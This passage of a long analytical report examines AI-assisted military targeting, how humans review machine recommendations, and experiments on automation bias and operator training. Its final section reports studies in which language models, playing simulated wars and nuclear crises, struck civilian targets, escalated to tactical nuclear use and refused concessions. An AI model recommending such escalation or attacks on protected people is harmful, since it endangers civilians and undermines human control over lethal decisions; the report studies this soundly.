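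Officials have been more willing to discuss who makes targeting decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Commander Gives Major Update On U.S. War Effort Against Iran* also quotes him saying that AI turns processes that took hours or days into seconds. Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

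These statements can be true whether the review is careful or cursory, because a person who approves a target after 20 seconds has still made the final decision.

### What the 86 seconds measure

The often-quoted 86 seconds per decision is actually the average time between targets struck. War on the Rocks gets the figure by dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000 strikes.

The average interval between strikes also depends on which part of the campaign is measured. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) gives a figure of 900 strikes in 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds. Over the first 38 days, US forces struck about 13,000 targets, or one about every four minutes. There is no reason to think that the care reviewers took increased in proportion to the interval.

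The average working time per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each of them worked, divided by the number of targets. If 100 reviewers each worked 40 hours in the weeks before the war, they would have four working hours for each of 1,000 targets. If five of them had to review every target in turn, each reviewer would have 48 minutes per target. Central Command hasn't published the number of reviewers or their hours, so outsiders can't calculate the actual average.

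Advance preparation clearly affected the pace of the strikes. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that US forces spent the first day working through a target list Central Command had kept for years. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, but the paper also suggests that staff were adding targets more slowly once the original list ran out, because they had to identify and validate each new one. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, has said that the command built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. The first day's strikes don't demonstrate that ability if most of the targets came from the existing list.

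An old target list gives reviewers more time but makes it more likely that the information is out of date, as it was at Minab. Once war became likely, staff had only days to assess and approve the targets. Some sites may have been studied carefully for hours in 2015 and then for a few minutes in February 2026. An average review time would hide this difference, which matters because only the recent review could have revealed a new school.

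A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that the campaign compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". It bases this on the number of targets and Cooper's remark about seconds, but Cooper was talking about sifting data, and neither shows how long people deliberated.

The exercise figures are better evidence for the same worry. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each target gets about 1% of the human labour it once did. Much of the lost labour may have been routine data gathering. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On that estimate, the 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. A cell of 20 would then have a third of the old analysis time, even if software did all the gathering. Cukor's percentages are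 rough and may not apply to the 2003 cell, but they suggest that automation has reduced the time people spend on analysis as well as on gathering data.

### Which checks people used

Human approval is the only safeguard that officials or companies report in all three wars, but what it involves varies greatly. A Ukrainian drone operator watching a vehicle on video can see something of what the weapon will hit, whereas an officer approving a name from Lavender may have no independent view of the person. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

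It is harder to confirm whether reviewers check targets against a second source. The Israeli military says its rules require an independent examination, while the officers say they didn't have to look at the underlying intelligence for Lavender's junior targets. US officials said in 2024 that people double-checked Maven's recommendations, but didn't say whether those people used information that Maven lacked. Merging all the feeds on one screen makes it easy to compare a radar track with a video, but it may also leave reviewers with no source outside the system.

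Forces have used numerical thresholds in at least two ways, to classify people as militants and to limit expected civilian deaths. Lavender reportedly rated people on a scale, and commanders chose the rating above which someone counted as a militant. Lowering that rating produces more targets without any change to the software. The two thresholds are separate, and commanders can relax both at once. If a military reports only that it has thresholds, outsiders learn very little, because the protection depends on where the thresholds are set.

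Maven's blue boxes are a simple safeguard that works at the moment of choice. They protect only the places that someone has entered correctly.

### Whether faster targeting spares civilians

Supporters of these systems argue that analysts who can see all the intelligence in one place will make fewer mistakes. Before Maven, much drone footage went unwatched, and some of it presumably showed civilians. Israeli press reports in 2021 credited AI with more precise strikes, fewer civilian deaths and a shorter conflict.

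Speed also has benefits beyond finding targets. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general who said AI had made some aircrews safer by cutting the time needed to get threat warnings to them from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning might send an aircraft on a detour, which is much less harmful than a wrongly approved strike.

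Critics reply that faster targeting leads to more strikes. Kurilla's account of Afghanistan supports this claim. He said the difficulty of gathering and analysing data had limited the pace of operations there, and that data analytics and AI later allowed many more strikes. When a shortage of analysts prevents a strike, it also prevents the harm the strike would have caused, although it may leave a dangerous enemy in place.

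A case from Syria shows how better detection can lead to an additional attack. In 2019, during the US raid on Islamic State's leader, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts what Barakat, who survived the strike, told the American broadcaster NPR. He said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The strike killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people then wrongly judged to be a threat, and the strike would probably not have happened without that detection.

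In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, said that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. Lewis added that militaries rarely get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

Whether supporters or critics are right depends partly on the casualty limit. As an invented example, suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on men in their homes, misidentifies ten of the men, and kills an average of three bystanders per strike. It kills 310 civilians: 300 bystanders and the ten misidentified men. Software that identified every man correctly would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 40 civilians. A stricter limit that made the army choose times and weapons that kill one bystander per strike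 would save 200, five times as many, even with the same identification errors.

Rough figures from the two air wars also suggest that software isn't the main influence on deaths per target. In the first month in Gaza, Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed, or about 0.4 for each target struck. By about 10 March, authorities had reported 1,200 deaths of all kinds in Iran, or about 0.2 per US target, and fewer counting Israel's targets too. Both campaigns used AI, so the difference probably has more to do with crowding, the kinds of target and the losses that commanders accepted. The early Iranian count was probably incomplete, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

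The argument that speed shortens wars has not held up well in Iran. Cooper said that US forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days, but O'Connor wrote in late November that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. A commander cannot tell from a system's ranking of targets whether hitting them will end the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

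### Missing records and interested witnesses

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in Iraq in February 2024 when a US strike hit a parked car a few metres away. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped find the targets of more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. When Airwars and The Independent later asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said that nothing indicated AI was used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those Maven had helped with.

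Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare them with strikes that didn't. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target. The agency that supplies Maven's image recognition already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI, so creating the record may only require copying that notice into the strike file.

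Official descriptions also seem to change with the occasion. Israeli officers advertised AI in 2021, but in 2024 their military described Lavender as just a database. Central Command credited Maven with helping in the 2024 strikes, then denied any sign that AI was involved when asked about a death. Two examples don't prove a pattern, and different people were speaking. But armed forces and vendors have an interest in linking AI with success, and anonymous critics may choose the worst episodes they saw.

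Even favourable claims about Maven conflict with each other. CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. According to NDTV, Cooper said it was double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, when there was no Maven. Both could be right only if CSIS and Cooper were measuring different things. Many of the news reports also repeat the same few disclosures, so ten articles about Claude's role may rely on two or three people.

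Shabibi tried to compare civilian harm in Somalia before and after US forces introduced Maven there in December 2017. He reports that harm rose and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, which could have caused the rise by itself. The comparison therefore counts against confident claims that Maven protected civilians there, but it can't show that Maven caused the additional harm.

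Because units received Maven at different times, a better study could compare the change in civilian harm in units that had just adopted it with the change over the same months in units that hadn't. For each strike, researchers would need to know whether software proposed the target, how long people reviewed it and what other sources they used, which casualty limit applied, and what an independent investigation found. They would also have to count the strikes so that they could compare total harm as well as harm per strike.

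If 2% of strikes were mistaken in one group and 1% in the other, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The campaign against Iran was large enough, but if nearly every strike there used Maven, the comparison strikes would have to come from elsewhere.

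## Experiments on how people use AI advice, and what training changes

Wartime records rarely show whether a reviewer accepted a recommendation because it was right or because a machine had made it. In an experiment, researchers know the correct answer and randomly assign people good or bad advice, so they can measure over-reliance (following wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting good advice). Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Training that makes people more suspicious of software could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

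### When nobody can check the advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most worrying results. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people from a university and another 423 online, none of them recruited as soldiers, each completed 12 rounds. In each round, they saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly generated opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

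| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot gave its opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After disagreeing with the robot, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot had told all participants that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

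Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. If a participant is right 72% of the time and an independent adviser is right with probability *p*, switching when they disagree improves accuracy only if the chance that just the adviser is right (0.28 × *p*) exceeds the chance that just the participant is right (0.72 × (1 − *p*)). This requires *p* to be above 72%. The online participants believed the robot was better than they were, rating its ability at the task 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own 2.85. They had no evidence for this, because nobody told them which answers had been right.

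Self-doubt mattered too. In the laboratory, initial confidence averaged 49% among people who deferred to the robot and 66% among those who kept their answer. Participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol they needed, so, like the Kabul strike team, they had more time but no new information.

### When the evidence stays in view

AI labels made no detectable difference in an Australian experiment where participants could see the target. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips each, about 20 seconds long. The cadets controlled a remote gun protecting a patrol and had to decide whether to shoot a stranger who might be holding a rifle or a camera. Some clips carried labels that imitated image-recognition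 software, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The researchers think the cadets gave the labels little weight because they trusted their own eyes.

There could be a real difference even though the experiment detected none. It produced 972 decisions, or about 324 for each kind of label if they were evenly divided. If cadets chose correctly between 50% and 80% of the time, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 9 to 11 percentage points, or larger if each cadet's decisions resembled one another. It would probably have missed the effect of a wrong label that caused three extra mistaken shootings in every hundred decisions.

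An American experiment compares future officers with civilians more directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested. They looked for over-reliance only in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against a guide.

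| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Their odds of following it were still about 61% lower after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI.

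Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody assigned people at random to attend West Point. The groups also took the test three years apart, and only 45% of the cadets invited took part. The public's practice score was barely above chance on a question with two possible answers, so many of them may have misunderstood the task or not cared about it. Background in AI, measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience, did not predict who followed wrong advice. Some relationship would be expected if lessons about AI were the main reason for the gap between the groups.

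These experiments suggest that over-reliance depends heavily on whether a person can check the advice. People followed a robot's random advice most of the time when the evidence had disappeared, and followed wrong advice much less often when the evidence was still on the screen. This is an inference from three experiments whose tasks and samples also differed in other ways, but it fits the results within the drone mission, where the least certain people deferred most. An officer looking at live video of a vehicle is closer to the Australian cadets, while one looking at a name and a score is closer to Holbrook's participants.

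### Rejecting good advice

The last line of the table probably exaggerates how often cadets under-relied on the AI. Kahn and colleagues take it to show that under-reliance is far more common than over-reliance, and that West Point does nothing to reduce it. But about half the advice was correct, so under-reliance in 44% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. A simpler explanation is that the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI, where keeping a correct answer would count as rejecting correct advice. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, that makes about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

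Better evidence of aversion comes from serving personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments in which a total of 2,015 members of the Israeli military used a replica of a real targeting system. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was larger when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

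Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles real targeting, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But it compares two sources of advice, and preferring one doesn't show how well people judge either. If participants approved 80% of bad strikes proposed by analysts and 70% of those proposed by software (invented figures), they would be averse to the software but still approve most of its mistakes. Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

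Officers' stated attitudes are cautious as well. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each rated how far they trusted a series of imaginary military AI systems whose features he varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1:

- average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones;
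- it was 0.68 when humans and machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous;
- the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with a system that killed two civilians at most;
- international regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation.

The officers hardly distinguished between ground, air and space systems, and it made little difference which other countries had adopted the technology. Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, but its scenario describes the US Army using a new technology in a large war. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how a head of government would treat advice about starting a war.

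The survey measured what officers say they trust. It gave them the number of civilians each system would kill, which no one knows when approving a real strike. An officer who strongly distrusts software that kills many civilians may still approve its recommendation if the display predicts one death. People can also misjudge their own behaviour. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Those who followed its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may have judged independently, or they may have found these justifications after the robot had persuaded them.

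### How experience, time and stakes change reliance

Experience with AI may increase over-reliance before it reduces it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used the same aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with a little background in AI were more prone to over-reliance than people with a lot, a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Very few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 West Point cadets three years later. The pattern is also a correlation, so it doesn't show how teaching someone more about AI would change their reliance on it. It is still a concern for anyone planning a half-day introduction to AI for officers.

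Experience with the task itself may matter more. People rely on a machine most when they doubt their own answer, so an image analyst who can recognise a field hospital has less need to accept the software's label. The cadets' better practice scores fit this explanation, but those scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker than confident claims about it suggest. The aircraft task combined time limits with other changes in difficulty, including hidden aircraft features, so the published comparisons can't isolate the effect of time. The drone mission had no time limit for the final image and still produced the highest rates of deference. A rushed reviewer probably skips checks that a patient one would make, but these experiments can't establish the number of seconds below which review stops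 working, or prove that doubling the time would help.

High stakes seem to make people more reluctant to attack, but bad advice can still sway them. Holbrook's participants changed their minds less readily when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. The Israeli personnel became warier of the software as expected collateral damage rose. This caution is welcome, but if it depends on the collateral damage estimate, it will be weakest where that estimate is wrongly low. For example, if the software predicts one death at a farmhouse because it missed the family next door, the stakes will look smaller than they are.

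### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between software and human analysts. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features, which show why a system made a recommendation, reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". Removing the gap is an improvement if the software deserves as much trust as the analysts. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers need to measure separately how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones.

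In a hypothetical example, software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, officers accept 63 of the right ones and four of the wrong ones. Explanations could lead them to accept 81 of the right ones and either two of the wrong ones, a clear improvement, or nine. Aversion would fall in both cases, and a study that measured only overall approval would not distinguish between them.

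A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the farmhouse, "vehicle pattern consistent with a command post" only restates the conclusion in more technical words, while "based on three intercepted calls, the latest nine days old" gives the analyst something to look up and a reason to doubt.

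Statements about reliability can also make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it is right. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly reacted to the description, changing their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases. The "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers had set accuracy at random. Kahn and colleagues reasonably take the cadets' behavior as a sign that they responded sensibly to evidence of quality, but this habit would help in the field only if the label was accurate for the conditions they were in. The overconfident Air Force targeting program would have misled them.

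A conversational manner slightly increases people's tendency to defer to AI. In Holbrook's online experiment, participants already gave way in 65% of disagreements when the robot silently displayed its opinion in a text box, and in about 68% or 69% when it talked and reacted to their choices. CSET raises a similar concern that language models may make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

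### From short sessions to real headquarters

A typical West Point participant finished in 12 minutes and earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. No participant in these experiments faced the death of a colleague or pressure from a general waiting for an answer. Most of the experiments used students and cadets instead of experienced officers. *Black Box Warfare* did use military personnel, but it presented them with simulated strikes. Real stakes might make people more careful, while exhaustion and the desire to protect friendly troops might make them less careful.

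The experiments also differ from military use in the quality of the advice. About half the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, and the robot's advice was worthless, whereas operators of a good military system would see it succeed repeatedly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Experiments in which the advice is often wrong may therefore underestimate how much people rely on a system that has been right for months.

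Participants in the aircraft task only responded to explicit recommendations, so the task also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Staff at Minab made this kind of error if they assumed that Maven would flag old intelligence.

In reports from Gaza, officers described approving names in about 20 seconds, which seems to contradict the Israeli experiments. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong about this and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Even if the officers' account is right, it is compatible with the experiments. A participant deciding about one strike is free to be suspicious, whereas an officer who has hundreds of names waiting, and whose commanders have said that checking isn't necessary, may follow the software without trusting it much. Kahn and colleagues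 argue more generally that if standing procedures require staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and a test of individual bias would miss it.

Shereshevsky considers scale a deeper problem than individual bias. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back only because they lacked the capacity to strike more. Software can remove that limit even if reviewers judge every target correctly. He says this argument is theoretical, and an experiment on single decisions can't test it.

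### Examinations for operators and education for commanders

Training can address the part of the problem that lies with individuals, but most of the proposals rest on analogy. Besides the role-specific examination for lethal operations, CSET wants operators to learn what a system can and can't do, and how stress and their own biases affect how they read its output. The obvious analogy is aviation, where pilots qualify separately on each type of large aircraft and return to a simulator for regular checks. None of the experiments above compared operators who had passed an examination with similar operators who hadn't, and the lower error rate at West Point can't replace that comparison.

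A useful examination would have to measure both how often candidates accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones. If an examiner plants 20 wrong recommendations among 40, a candidate who rejects everything will catch all the errors but also reject all the correct ones. Even a candidate who catches only the 20 planted errors could plausibly miss up to about 14% of such errors in future, because someone with that miss rate would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

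The content of training should depend on the job. An image analyst needs to recognise the conditions in which a classifier fails, while a targeting officer needs to find out how old a record is. Some non-military evidence supports this kind of specific knowledge. In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 answers from student tests, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, and they wanted a clear statement of their duties. Because these were design workshops, they recorded what participants found useful but did not measure whether it helped them catch more errors.

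Commanders and legal advisers need a different education from operators because they set the conditions in which operators work. One officer in Lushenko's survey said strike systems with no human to hold accountable should have "precision above 95 percent accuracy". A system could meet that standard and still be wrong in most of its nominations if real targets are rare. A commander who understands this will ask how many civilian objects the software examined before asking about its accuracy. A legal adviser should know which harms a collateral damage estimate leaves out and whether a second source is independent of the first.

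They also need to know when a record of accuracy stops being a useful guide. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College's press, argues that reliability is a reasonable basis for trust when AI classifies objects or summarises information, but a weaker one when AI generates plans. None of the experiments described here asked people to find the flaw in a campaign plan, so they support only the teaching about classification and strike approval. They also didn't test a course for commanders or lawyers. The pattern Horowitz and Kahn found suggests testing such a course before making it compulsory, since a short one might increase confidence faster than understanding.

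### Practice with a system that is wrong

Practising on the software's errors has more experimental support. If people become careless with software that is always right, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, exercises in which it sometimes fails should keep them alert. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had lacked this kind of practice. It is uncertain how long the benefit would last once operators returned to a system that rarely failed.

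Exposing trainees to errors probably isn't enough without feedback. The robot in Holbrook's study disagreed with participants in half of all rounds, yet most still trusted it, presumably because nothing revealed that it was guessing. An instructor should therefore tell trainees which recommendations were wrong and what they could have checked. The planted errors should also resemble likely ones, because practising on a truck labelled as an aircraft won't prepare an analyst for a school correctly labelled as a former barracks.

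Holbrook and colleagues also suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced over-reliance among people planning healthy meals. This may help, but participants in their own study committed to an answer before receiving the robot's, and still reversed it in most cases where the two differed. Deciding first is unlikely to protect people much if they have nothing to look at when the machine's answer differs from theirs.

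### Drills without the system

Dobos and colleagues describe the concern that soldiers who leave ethical judgements to software may become worse at making them through lack of practice, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Their experiment couldn't test this with 12 short clips, because detecting a loss of skill would require following the same people for months or years.

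The analogy with flying is stronger for skill loss. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because heavy use of autopilots can erode the skills they need when automation fails. Military staffs face the same risk whenever an enemy jams their communications. But pilots get constant feedback about their mistakes, while a staff that picks targets without software may not find out for months whether it chose well.

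*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of classification experiments published in 2023, found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers took it away. The errors didn't decline over the following trials, and participants extended the bias to ambiguous cases. They may have learned the AI's faulty rule as their own. If analysts do the same, they could end up practicing the system's mistakes in drills without it, so instructors would need cases with known answers.

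A drill also has to reflect how much work a cell can do without the system. The 20-person cell in the US Army's Maven exercises could not have done the same work by hand, however skilled its members were. Practising without the system would force a commander to decide in advance which targets to drop, instead of discovering during an attack that the cell was approving all of them with less care.

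### Testing the operator and the machine as one unit

CSET treats the person and the software as a single system whose abilities and limits need to be understood together. The experiments support this view better than they support any particular training course. Holbrook's laboratory participants were right 72% of the time on their own, but their accuracy fell to about 54% in the half of the rounds where the robot disagreed with them. Assuming agreement left accuracy unchanged, the pair was right about 63% of the time overall, a drop that testing the participants alone would have missed.

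Even good software needs such a test. Lushenko cites research in which humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Operators can lose the benefit of an accurate classifier by overruling it when it is right, and even careful operators can become less accurate by accepting its errors.

A military trial could randomly assign real teams to work without the software, with it, or with it after a particular type of training. Testers would use cases with known answers, keep wrong recommendations about as rare as they are in service, and record missed threats as well as mistaken approvals. They should include the whole chain from analyst to commander, because five people who each assume someone else has checked a label may do worse than one person who knows it is unchecked. Repeating the trial after six months of ordinary use would show whether the training's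 effects last, which a 12-minute session cannot measure.

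## Language models tested in simulated wars and crises

Unlike most tasks in the experiments on people, drafting a whole course of action has no correct answer, so researchers look for tendencies in how language models respond. They describe a war or crisis to a model and ask it to act or advise, either by choosing from a menu or in its own words. They repeat this many times because the model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. They score the answers, for example by how violent they are or how many of the chosen targets the law protects.

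In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues set the pattern for these tests with a game in which language models ran eight invented countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in both studies.

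### Civilian targets in a simulated air war

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's game to study which targets models attack. A single model controls all six invented countries, one of which has just launched a surprise air and missile offensive against its neighbour. On each of 14 turns, every country can take up to three actions from a menu of 30, not counting messages. Half the actions on the menu are strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran the game 30 times with each of three models, setting ten of each model's runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

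| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Turns 10–14 with a civilian strike | 47% | 16% | 13% |

The models differed mainly in how often they started attacking civilian targets. In the runs where this happened, each model averaged about five such strikes. The region made little difference, but the share of turns with a civilian strike rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to 25.3% in the last five. A test that asked each model a single question would have missed this rise. Drinkall did not establish the cause, but copies of the same model ran all six countries and may have been responding to each other's attacks.

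Drinkall also assigned each dual-use or civilian strike an assumed death toll, the average toll of three of the deadliest comparable attacks of the past decade. These tolls range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average per strike rose from 16.5 deaths early in the game to 27.7 late in the game. These numbers are less reliable than the strike counts. The main text assigns 86 deaths to a refugee camp, while the appendix assigns 64 to the camp and 86 to a school. Like any collateral damage estimate, the measure leaves out military advantage.

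About half the actions available to the models were strikes, which may well have encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges. But the models did avoid civilian targets to a considerable extent. If every country had used all its actions and chosen them at random, each run would have included about 43 civilian strikes. The worst model averaged 3.47, although a headquarters would want none.

The menu also labelled every target correctly. The option to strike a refugee camp was described as causing extensive civilian harm, so the game measured whether a model would choose an obviously protected target. At Minab, by contrast, the database wrongly listed the school as a military building, so a model with a perfect score in Drinkall's game could still have recommended that strike.

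### Nuclear crises played as games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action at the same time, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At nuclear levels, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would escalate the chosen action. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

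| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last two lines differ because the accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

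At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation that pressure can overcome, though he can't confirm this without access to the training. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, including one about the regime's survival and one about fear of a first strike, so the stakes may explain part of the difference. There were 21 games in total, so each model played only a handful in each condition.

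The rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won. Payne's results therefore show how far models will escalate when escalation is rewarded, but not how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a government that stood to lose its cities.

Changing the available moves can also change the outcome. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and a single attack ended the game. Letting them communicate made simultaneous first strikes less common, so a larger share of the remaining wars began with an attack by only one side.

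### Models asked to recommend

Jensen and colleagues tested models in a role closer to an adviser's. Experts at CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to recommend what a named country should do. They varied the country and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it also helps build planning software for the US military.

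In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the two nuclear options together made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of answers.

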